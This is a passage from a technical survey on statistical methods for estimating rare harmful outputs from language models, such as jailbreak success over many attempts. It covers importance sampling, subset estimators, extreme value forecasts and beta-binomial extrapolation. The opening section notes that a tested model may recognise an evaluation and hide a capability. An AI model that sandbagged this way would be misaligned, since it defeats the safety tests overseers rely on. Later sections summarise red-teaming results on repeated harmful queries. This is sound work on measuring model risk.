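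Small control tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against the positive control, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 55% to 99.7%. Even if the rate against safe models is known to be exactly 10%, one failed campaign could cut the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of from 2 to about 350.

The control may also differ from the model under test. If the tested model recognizes an evaluation and hides a capability that the control shows, the success rate measured on the control will be too high for the tested model. A failed campaign is then weaker evidence of safety than calculated, and repeating the campaign against the same control will not reveal the error.

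## Can testing concentrate on rare failures and stay unbiased?

Plain sampling requires a very large number of outputs when failures are rare. If p is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 10% of p takes about a million outputs for a single prompt. Choosing prompts carefully doesn't solve this, because failures are rare among the outputs for each prompt.

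A tester can find failures faster by sampling from a version of the model altered to produce harmful outputs more often. If the altered model fails in 50 of 100 attempts, its estimated failure probability is 0.5, but the original model's p could still be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Likewise, putting n = 100 and c = 50 into the subset formula would estimate θ_k for the altered model. *Importance sampling* corrects for the change by giving less weight to outputs that the altered model produces more often than the original does.

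### Reweighting the outputs

Call the original model the *target model*. Write P(x) for the probability that it answers the prompt with text x, Q(x) for the altered model's probability of the same text, and h(x) for the judge's label, 1 or 0. The failure probability is the total probability of all unsafe texts:

p = Σ P(x) h(x), summed over all texts x.

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

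p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is the average of w(x)h(x) over draws from the altered model, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the *importance weight*. A tester can therefore draw n outputs x_1 to x_n from the altered model and compute

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(x_j) h(x_j), summed over j from 1 to n,

which is an unbiased estimate of the target model's p.

For a simple example, suppose there are only two possible outputs.

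| Output | Target model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Safe | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |

If 48 of 100 draws are unsafe, the estimate is 48 × 0.0002/100 = 0.000096. Its standard deviation is 0.00001, or 10% of p. Plain sampling needs about a million outputs to reach that precision. This example is easier than real testing, because a tester who knew the only unsafe text could compute p directly from the target model. Real models can write far too many unsafe texts to list, and their weights differ.

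The estimate is unbiased only if the altered model can produce every unsafe text that the target model can. This is the *support condition*. The altered model doesn't have to be able to produce every safe text, because safe texts contribute 0 to the estimate whatever their weight.

### When one kind of failure has a large weight

Meeting the support condition doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Suppose the target model has two kinds of failure, A and B, each with probability 0.00005, so that p is again 0.0001. The altered model produces A half the time but B once in 10,000 draws. The weight is 0.0001 for A and 0.5 for B.

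In a test of 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value. If B appears once, the estimate jumps to about 0.00055, more than five times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value over many tests, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to it.

The usual standard error does not reveal that B is missing. Without B, every unsafe output has the same small weight, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.000047 to 0.000053. About nine in ten such tests would therefore produce a narrow interval that excludes the true p.

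Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that separates the two problems:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the altered model's failure probability. D measures how unevenly the altered model raises the probabilities of different unsafe texts, and is 0 if they all rise by the same factor. In the two-output example, (1 − r)/r is 1 and D/r is 0. With failures A and B, (1 − r)/r is still about 1, but D/r is about 2,500. Making failures more frequent reduces only part of the variance, and can increase the rest if the altered model concentrates on a few kinds of failure.

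Long outputs are more likely to have large weights, because the weight of a text is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 5% less likely than the target model does, the weight of the text is about 169.

Angell and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities at every token, which guarantees the support condition but doesn't usefully limit the weights. With a 10% share for the target model, each token's ratio can be as high as 10, so the limit for 100 tokens is 10^100. A tester can get a much lower limit by choosing one of the two models at random for each whole output. If the target model gets 10% of the draws and the tester computes Q for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10. But if the altered model never produces B, the mixture will produce it only once in 200,000 draws, so a short test would still miss it.

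### A test on 313 harmful queries

Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on the five open models and 313 StrongREJECT queries from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each target model, they used 10% of the queries to choose the settings of the altered model. They then used those settings to draw 1,000 outputs for each of the 313 queries, and compared the weighted estimates with plain estimates from 10,000 outputs.

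The two sets of estimates generally agreed. The researchers report that, across their experiments, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 ordinary queries for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behaviour. These savings are in the number of samples, and don't account for the computing time needed to run each weighted output through the target model to get its probability, or the work of choosing the settings.

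The comparison is least informative for the rarest failures. It left out queries for which 10,000 plain outputs contained no failure, so only about 56 of the 313 queries remained for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion also distorts the results for the remaining queries. If a query's failure probability p is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 outputs have about a 10% chance of containing a failure. When they do, the plain estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, so a correct weighted estimate looks at least ten times too low. Some of the method's estimates are far smaller, such as about 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one query, and 10,000 plain outputs cannot confirm them.

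The evidence for the high estimates is better. For each of 100 queries, the researchers took the rewrite with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 plain outputs from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of these rewrites gave at least one harmful output, compared with 11% of the original queries. The figures were 31% and 5% for Phi-4, and 64% and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the outputs were new, luck in the original estimates can't explain the difference.

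### Carrying the estimate to k attempts

The obvious next step is to put p̂ into 1 − (1 − p̂)^k. This brings back the plug-in estimator's bias, even though p̂ is unbiased. Write g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For small errors in p̂, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

E[g(p̂)] ≈ g(p) + ½ g″(p) Var(p̂),

and since g″(p) = −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2), the bias is about

−C(k, 2) (1 − p)^(k − 2) Var(p̂).

With p = 0.0001 and k = 10,000, the true θ_k is 0.632. The bias is about −0.002 if the standard deviation of p̂ is 10% of p, and about −0.046 if it is 50% of p. The approximation is inaccurate when the weights are very uneven. In the example with failures A and B, it gives a bias of −0.46 for 1,000 draws, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.45, so the actual bias is −0.18.

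Averaging over subsets removes the bias here too. Let z_j = w(x_j)h(x_j), the weighted score of draw j, which has expectation p. For a group S of k independent draws, the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations, so

E[∏ (1 − z_j)] = (1 − p)^k, with the product taken over the draws in S.

The average of 1 − ∏(1 − z_j) over all C(n, k) groups is therefore an unbiased estimate of θ_k. It has the same form as the average in Walder and Karkhanis' proof, but with weighted scores instead of 0s and 1s. If every weight is 1, it reduces to the subset estimator. *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) uses the same approach for a different weighted quantity.

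The scores now take many values, so counting safe groups no longer works, but there is still no need to go through every group. *A symbolic method for k-statistics* points out that a U-statistic with a polynomial kernel can be written in terms of *elementary symmetric polynomials*, which are sums of products over all groups of a given size. These sums can be built up one draw at a time. Let y_j = 1 − z_j, and let e_r(j) be the sum, over all groups of r among the first j draws, of the product of their y values. Each group either leaves out draw j or includes it, so

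e_r(j) = e_r(j − 1) + y_j × e_(r−1)(j − 1),

starting from e_0 = 1, with e_r(0) = 0 for r of 1 or more. The estimate is 1 − e_k(n)/C(n, k), and the calculation takes about n × k steps. For large samples, it is safer to store the average product A_r(j) = e_r(j)/C(j, r), which avoids enormous numbers:

A_r(j) = [(j − r)/j] × A_r(j − 1) + (r/j) × y_j × A_(r−1)(j − 1).

Suppose four draws have weighted scores of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and k = 2. The y values are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.7. After the first draw e_2 is 0, and the next three draws raise it to 1, 2.8 and 4.83. Four draws form six pairs, so the estimate is 1 − 4.83/6 = 0.195. The plug-in estimate is again slightly lower, at 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

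This weighted U-statistic can give estimates below 0 or above 1, because the factor 1 − z_j is negative for any unsafe output with a weight above 1. With n = k = 2, scores of 0 and 5 give an estimate of 5, and scores of 5 and 5 give −15.

Large weights also make the variance very high when k is large. Suppose p is 0.0001 and one kind of failure accounts for a tenth of it, but the altered model produces that kind only once in 10 million draws. Its weight is then 100. With n = k = 10,000 and small weights for all other failures, about 999 tests in 1,000 would give an estimate near 0.59, and the remaining one would usually give about 41. Capping estimates at 1 would remove these impossible values but make the average too low.

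The number of draws must also be at least k, which loses much of the saving from importance sampling. Importance sampling can estimate p = 0.0001 well from 100 draws, but 100 draws are too few to form a group of k = 10,000. The tester would need at least 10,000 draws, which is how many plain sampling takes on average to find one failure. The plug-in estimate is therefore the practical choice when the weights are fairly even, and the tester can use the bias formula to check it.

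### Threats to a weighted estimate

Reusing the same draws to choose the altered model and to estimate p can bias the result. Suppose a tester runs the test with failures A and B on ten equally good altered models, then reports the estimate with the smallest standard error. That estimate will almost always come from a test in which B never appeared, so it will almost always be half the true p. Choosing the smallest standard error removes the high estimates that would have made the average correct. Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues avoid this by choosing an altered model first and then drawing new outputs from it.

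New draws don't help with a kind of failure that the altered model never produces. If it never produced B, the estimate would settle at 0.00005. A common diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is low when a few weights dominate. Applied to the unsafe outputs here, it would take its highest possible value, because every A has the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that the measure can't reveal failures that are absent from the sample. Running several altered models built in different ways is a partial safeguard, since a large disagreement between their estimates would show that at least one is missing something.

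An estimate of 0 is also weaker evidence when the outputs come from an altered model. After 1,000 safe outputs from the target model, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%. After 1,000 safe outputs from an altered model, that bound applies only to the altered model's failure probability. If the tester uses the mixture in which no weight exceeds 10, p can be at most ten times the mixture's failure probability, so the upper bound on p is about 3%.

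Estimates of zero also make methods hard to compare, because many measures of relative error are infinite or undefined at 0. Angell and colleagues raised estimates below one in a million to that value before plotting them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that turned zeros into positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. They propose a penalty that stays finite at 0 and can be larger for underestimates than for overestimates. Yang and colleagues count a zero as an infinite error and report the 95th percentile of the error across repeated tests.

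A judge's mistake can distort a weighted test more than a plain one. In the two-output example, safe outputs have a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them among 100 draws, the mistake adds 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true p. One false flag among 10,000 plain outputs would add only 0.0001. Over many tests, a given rate of false flags on safe outputs adds the same amount to both estimates on average, but one false flag can make the estimate from a single weighted test far too high. Testers should therefore check by hand any flagged output with an unusually large weight.

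Finally, the tester needs exact probabilities from both models for every token in each output, at the temperature and other settings in question. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018), which concerns judging one decision rule with data collected under another, notes that importance sampling may no longer be unbiased if the sampling probabilities or their ratios are estimates. Small errors also multiply across tokens. If each token's ratio is 0.1% too high, the weight of a 500-token output is about 65% too high. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models.

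### Other methods for rare events

Wu and Hilton had earlier studied models that always chose the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the input instead. They estimated how often a random input would lead a small model to choose a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established the true values with about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling over inputs generally did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling had to find an input that triggered the token, and often returned 0 when it couldn't.

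Parulekar and Liu use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if reaching each of six successive levels has a 10% chance given the level before, the probability of reaching the last is one in a million. The method is unbiased in its ideal form, but their version samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so its estimates can be biased. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which a developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

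In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a technique from statistical physics to study how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Their algorithm repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme readability scores by a known amount. They ran it with several strengths of this weighting, then combined the samples to recover the original distribution. The method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did with roughly the same number of generated tokens.

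In its basic form, this method needs only the model's outputs, not its token probabilities, which makes it attractive for outside testers. However, it needs a graded score that shows which safe outputs are closer to failure. Its estimates can also be biased, though they approach the true values as the runs get longer. In the far tail, doubling the run length changed some estimates by nearly their own size. When Yang and colleagues gave the method 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method, it recorded no events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

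Yang and colleagues train a separate altered model for each event, with a penalty for moving too far from the target model. They tested this method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, mostly the appearance of particular words. Some of these events had probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, a small model. To estimate those probabilities to within a factor of ten in 95% of tests, the method typically needed about 1,100 draws, while plain sampling needed about 92 million.

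Training takes a lot of compute, though, and for more common events it can use more compute than it saves. The table shows the paper's results for five events in which three given words appear in order in a ten-token output.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Weighted samples needed | Plain cost divided by weighted cost, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
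| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the method needed over 100 times fewer samples than plain sampling but more than twice as much computing. Plain sampling needed about 3/p samples in each row, in line with the rule of three, because an estimate of 0 counts as an infinite error. Angell and colleagues' approach should need less computing at such probabilities, because it requires no training and spreads the computing used to choose the settings over many queries.

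### The worst query among unseen ones

Once testers have a failure probability for each query in a sample, they can ask how risky the worst query will be among many new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose failure probability is at most τ. If the new queries are independent draws from the same source, the chance that at least one of n exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

This is the formula for θ_k with queries in place of attempts, so the subset estimator also applies if the tester has evaluated at least n queries.

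Angell and colleagues estimated F directly from the shares they observed in 30% of their rewritten queries. This works only for levels of risk that some of those queries reached. If none of the roughly 2,300 queries exceeds τ, the forecast chance that any new query will exceed it is 0, no matter how many there are. But even if the queries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds τ would be 73%. The true bound is higher because many of the queries were rewrites of one another.

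To forecast risks beyond those in the sample, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned to *extreme value theory*, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as it grows. They convert each query's failure probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

If the tail of these scores follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard forms in extreme value theory, then the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate the score that only one query in n should exceed.

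In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose p is typically 0.0001% for the worst of 100 queries and 0.01% for the worst of 1,000. That increase in p reduces −log p by a third, so the forecast for p is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores were normally distributed. The researchers count a method as biased if its forecasts are too low more or less than 50% of the time, but such a method can still be right on average. In the example with failures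 A and B, the estimate of p has the right average and is too low about 90% of the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single output, 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where p_i is the chance that the output for query i fails. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to fail. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on a typical measure, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

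Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Computing this takes a single run of the model, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telling keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to get such probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues' estimates could now be used for this.

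The forecasts still assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which isn't true when attackers adapt to the model. They also rely on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can change the slope of the line. The winner's curse adds to this problem when the scores are estimates.

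## What can be said about more attempts than were sampled?

Real attackers or users may make far more attempts than a test does. For example, a tester with n = 100 outputs per prompt may want to know θ_1000, which the subset estimator can't estimate from 100 outputs. Outside testers usually can't use importance sampling either, so they have to accept a range of possible values or make an assumption about how p varies between prompts.

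### Why no unbiased estimate exists for one prompt

The expectation of any estimate from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, because each sequence of scores has a probability of that form, while θ_k has degree k. If k is greater than n, the difference between the two has degree k and is zero for at most k values of p, so the estimate is biased at every other p. Adding randomness to the estimation rule doesn't help, because replacing each random estimate with its average leaves the expectation unchanged.

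The simplest case is estimating the risk over two attempts from one sampled output (n = 1, k = 2). An estimator gives one number after a safe output and another after an unsafe one, so its expectation is a straight line in p. The target, θ_2 = 2p − p², is a curve that a line can meet at no more than two points, so no estimator is unbiased for every p. The line p + 1/8 has the smallest worst-case bias, 0.125, but it requires an estimated probability of 1.125 after an unsafe output.

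The tester can still get a confidence interval for θ_k at any k by converting the Clopper–Pearson interval for p, but the resulting interval is very wide. With one unsafe output among 100, the 95% interval for θ_1000 runs from 22% to over 99.9%.

### What the counts from many prompts reveal

For a benchmark, the target is the average of θ_k over prompts, which is what θ_k means in the rest of this section. It depends on how the p_i are distributed. Write M_j for the average of p^j over prompts, called the j-th *moment* of that distribution. Expanding (1 − p)^k gives

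θ_k = 1 − Σ (−1)^j C(k, j) M_j, summed over j from 0 to k.

For j up to n, the tester can estimate M_j without bias from the share of groups of j outputs that are entirely unsafe. For k above n, the sum includes moments that the tester can't estimate this way. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that no other method can recover them in general. If prompts are random draws with n outputs each, the first n moments determine how often each count c occurs. Adding prompts makes the estimates of those moments more precise but gives no direct information about moment n + 1.

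Two different benchmarks can therefore produce the same counts. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first benchmark, and in the second it is 0.211 for half the prompts and 0.789 for the other half. The first three moments agree, so θ_1, θ_2 and θ_3 are 50%, 66.7% and 75% in both. With three outputs per prompt, the benchmarks would be indistinguishable however many prompts were tested. But θ_10 is 90.9% in the first and 95.3% in the second. After 100 attempts, about one prompt in 100 still has no failure in the first benchmark, compared with one in 41 billion in the second. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair that agrees up to n = 64.

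The moments usually leave a range of possible values for θ_k when k is larger than the number of attempts sampled. An exception is when M_1 equals M_2, because every p must then be 0 or 1, and θ_k is the same for every k.

### Bounds that need no model

A simple version of that range uses only θ_n. Let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that n attempts on a prompt are all safe. Its average over prompts is 1 − θ_n. The chance that k attempts are all safe is X^(k/n), which is no larger than X when k is above n, so θ_k is at least θ_n. And because x^(k/n) is a convex function of x, Jensen's inequality puts the average of X^(k/n) at (1 − θ_n)^(k/n) or higher. Together these give

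θ_n ≤ θ_k ≤ 1 − (1 − θ_n)^(k/n).

If θ_100 = 0.2, then θ_1000 lies between 0.2 and 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893. It is 0.2 if a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, and 0.893 if every prompt has p = 0.22%. The range is narrower for smaller extrapolations, so θ_200 can't exceed 0.36.

A tester can only estimate θ_100, which widens the range further. If 20 of 100 randomly drawn prompts fail at least once in 100 outputs each, the Clopper–Pearson interval for θ_100 is 12.7% to 29.2%. Using 12.7% to calculate the lower end of the range and 29.2% to calculate the upper end gives 13% to 97% for θ_1000.

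The counts contain more information than this. In the first extreme case, the risky prompts would fail 100 times out of 100. In the second, most prompts with a failure would have just one. Let f_1 be the expected share of prompts with exactly one unsafe output among n. Attempt number j raises θ by the average of p(1 − p)^(j − 1), which never increases with j. For attempt n, this average is f_1/n, because a single failure is equally likely to fall in any of the n positions. Each later attempt can add no more than that, so

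θ_k ≤ θ_n + (k − n) × f_1/n.

With θ_100 = 0.2 and f_1 = 0.01, this lowers the upper limit on θ_1000 from 0.893 to 0.29.

Singh and Singh calculate the narrowest range that the complete set of counts allows. They use public data from Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or coding problem. An unsolved problem corresponds to a prompt with no unsafe output, so the table gives the equivalent of 1 − θ_1000.

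| Model and problems | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts per problem | Range from 64 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The ranges in the last column make extrapolation look more promising than it is, because they assume that the tester knows exactly how often each count occurs, as if the benchmark had unlimited problems with the same mix of difficulty. Real benchmarks have about a hundred problems. For a benchmark the size of the one in the first row, with 16 attempts per problem, the interval that Singh and Singh can guarantee typically runs from almost 0 to 41.7%. This interval uses only the share of problems with no success,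 so a better method could narrow it, but they haven't implemented one yet.

### Why averages often follow power laws

Most forecasts narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. The starting point is a pattern in the data. For a single prompt with p = 0.01, the chance that every attempt is safe falls from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. The average over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly, roughly as a *power law*:

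1 − θ_k ≈ A × k^(−b).

Under a power law, making ten times as many attempts always divides the remaining safe share by 10^b, which is only about 3 when b = 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain how exponential declines for individual prompts can average out to a power law. After k attempts, the prompts without a failure are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the average depends on how many such prompts there are. Suppose the density of prompts near p = 0 is C × p^(b − 1). For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then gives

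∫ C p^(b − 1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the reverse under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies a density of this form near zero.

This explains an exception in Hughes and colleagues' jailbreaking data, where θ_k for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had failed within the sampling budget, so there was no build-up of prompts near p = 0. Extrapolation is difficult because the power law comes from prompts with very small p, and n outputs are too few to distinguish well between values of p below 1/n.

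### Extending a straight line

A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The usual forecasting method was therefore to estimate θ_k for k from 1 to n, plot −log θ_k against k on those axes, and extend the line. (When θ_k is near 1, −log θ_k is almost equal to 1 − θ_k.) Besides the problem of correlated and unequal errors, Kazdan and colleagues object that some benchmarks may not follow a power law at all, and that others follow one only at large k, beyond the range the tester can observe.

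For example, suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 for 99% of prompts and is 0 for the other 1%. The share of prompts still without a failure after k attempts, or safe share, is 0.99/(k + 1) + 0.01. The first term dominates for small k and the second for large k. A line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a safe share of 0.24% after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 1.1%.

Kazdan and colleagues found that these lines made particularly poor predictions on recorded data, often giving success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues had already suggested fitting a distribution to the p_i instead. Their method sorts the observed rates into bins, which lets it handle prompts with no successes. But Kazdan and colleagues found that it puts too many prompts near p = 0 and so consistently underestimates θ_k at large k.

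### The beta-binomial fit

Kazdan and colleagues' alternative fits a beta distribution directly to the counts. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1), so α plays the role of b in the power law. With the fitted α and β, the forecast is

θ_k = 1 − ∏ (β + j)/(α + β + j), for j from 0 to k − 1.

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt is safe, given that the first j attempts on that prompt were safe. The factors rise towards 1 because a prompt with a long safe record probably has a small p.

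They tested the method on recorded data with 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems or harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts with the recorded rates. The beta-binomial fit with adaptive allocation came closest to those rates across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the allocation, because they couldn't isolate its effect with the real data.

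In a simulation with 64 prompts, p spread evenly from 0 to 1, and four outputs per prompt, the beta-binomial fit had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points at k = 1,000, while the binned method had a typical error of 17 points. An even spread is itself a beta distribution, with α = β = 1, so the simulation doesn't test how well the fit works when the assumed shape is wrong.

Assuming a beta distribution can be wrong because some prompts may never fail. For example, a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5 has an average p of 10%, as does the earlier benchmark in which half the prompts have p = 0 and half have p = 0.2. Their values of θ_10 are also close, at 45.3% for the beta distribution and 44.6% for the benchmark, but θ_1000 is 93.5% for the beta distribution and 50% for the benchmark. A beta distribution has no group of prompts at exactly p = 0, so its θ_k approaches 100% as k grows.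 Accordingly, equal sampling gave forecasts that were too high in Kazdan and colleagues' simulation with half the prompts at p = 0.

### SABER's anchored forecast

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses the same beta-binomial fit in a method called SABER. For large k, the product above is close to a power law:

1 − θ_k ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

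The factor in square brackets is the same for every k. Dividing the formula for k attempts by the formula for n attempts removes it and leaves

θ_k ≈ 1 − (1 − θ_n) × (n/k)^α.

This forecast is *anchored* to the measured θ_n and takes only α from the fit. If θ_100 = 0.75 and α = 0.37, the forecast for θ_1000 is 1 − 0.25 × 0.427 = 0.893.

The researchers tested it on 159 harmful queries from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per query for each of the 12 combinations, then used random samples of 100 attempts to forecast θ_1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimator. The plug-in estimator does badly here because it assigns a risk of 0 for all k to any query with no failures in 100 attempts.

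This is a strong result for a tenfold extrapolation, but it has limits. The forecast was up to 6 points too low in nine of the 12 combinations, a tendency the researchers acknowledge. The attacks were also very successful, with true values of θ_1000 between 72% and 100%, so the test provides little evidence about models that rarely fail. The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations. The researchers suggest that it did not pass in the other three because too many queries failed almost always or almost never.

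The anchored formula is also accurate only when n is well above β. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.4 to 16, which is low enough for n = 100, but β can be much larger when failures are rare. If α = 1 and β = 400, for example, θ_100 is 0.2 and θ_1000 is 0.714, but the anchored formula gives 0.92 for θ_1000, which is above the model-free limit of 0.893. The paper's correction, which adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and k in the formula, gives the correct value of 0.714 in this case.

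Rearranging the anchored formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target risk t:

k ≈ n × [(1 − θ_n)/(1 − t)]^(1/α).

For three combinations, the researchers used 200 attempts per query to predict how many attempts θ_k would need to reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Assuming a beta distribution also changes how a tester should divide a fixed number of outputs among prompts. In the paper's calculations for 10,000 outputs with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the error in α was lowest with about ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. Without the assumption, Singh and Singh's theorem is a reason to sample more outputs per prompt, since only those reveal further moments. Sampling about ten per prompt therefore gives a precise forecast, but its accuracy depends heavily on the beta shape being right.

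Singh and Singh tested that shape by fitting it to counts from 64 attempts per problem, with no sampling noise, and forecasting the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They compared the forecasts with estimates based on all 10,000 attempts, adjusting the estimates slightly for problems with no successes.

| Model and problems | Estimated share unsolved | Beta-binomial forecast |
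|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% | 72.3% |

These errors are small in percentage points, at most about 4, but in relative terms the GSM8K forecast is more than 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13%, while all the others were above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted mainly to the easy problems barely reflects it. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, model-free ranges and model-based forecasts separately.

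### From polynomial to exponential growth

Forecasts based on power laws can also be too low if the safest prompts still have a substantial p. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work from Harvard's Kempner Institute, show what happens when no prompt has p below some minimum p_min. Every prompt's safe probability then contains the factor (1 − p_min)^k, and the average becomes approximately

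1 − θ_k ≈ A × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk), where μ = −ln(1 − p_min).

If p_min is 0, μ is also 0, and the formula is a power law with exponent ν. If p_min is 0.01, the exponential factor alone reduces the safe share to 0.004% by k = 1,000.

In experiments on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the remaining safe share fell roughly as a power law for plain harmful requests. Adding text designed to defeat safety training made this share fall much faster, as the exponential formula predicts. The change depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's defences. Halder and colleagues found that the share still roughly followed a power law for a stronger GPT model under attack, but not for Llama-3.2-3B. A forecast fitted to plain requests could therefore badly underestimate the risk from repeated attacks on a weak model.

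*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. On any finite list of prompts that can all fail, the prompt with the lowest p eventually accounts for almost all of the average chance that every output is safe. That average then falls exponentially, whatever the wider population looks like. Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. The exponential decline began later in larger random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts. The explanation could also account for the effect of attack text, since an attack that raises every p would make the decline start earlier. The exponential forecast is right for a fixed list of prompts either way, but the dispute matters for claims about harmful requests in general.

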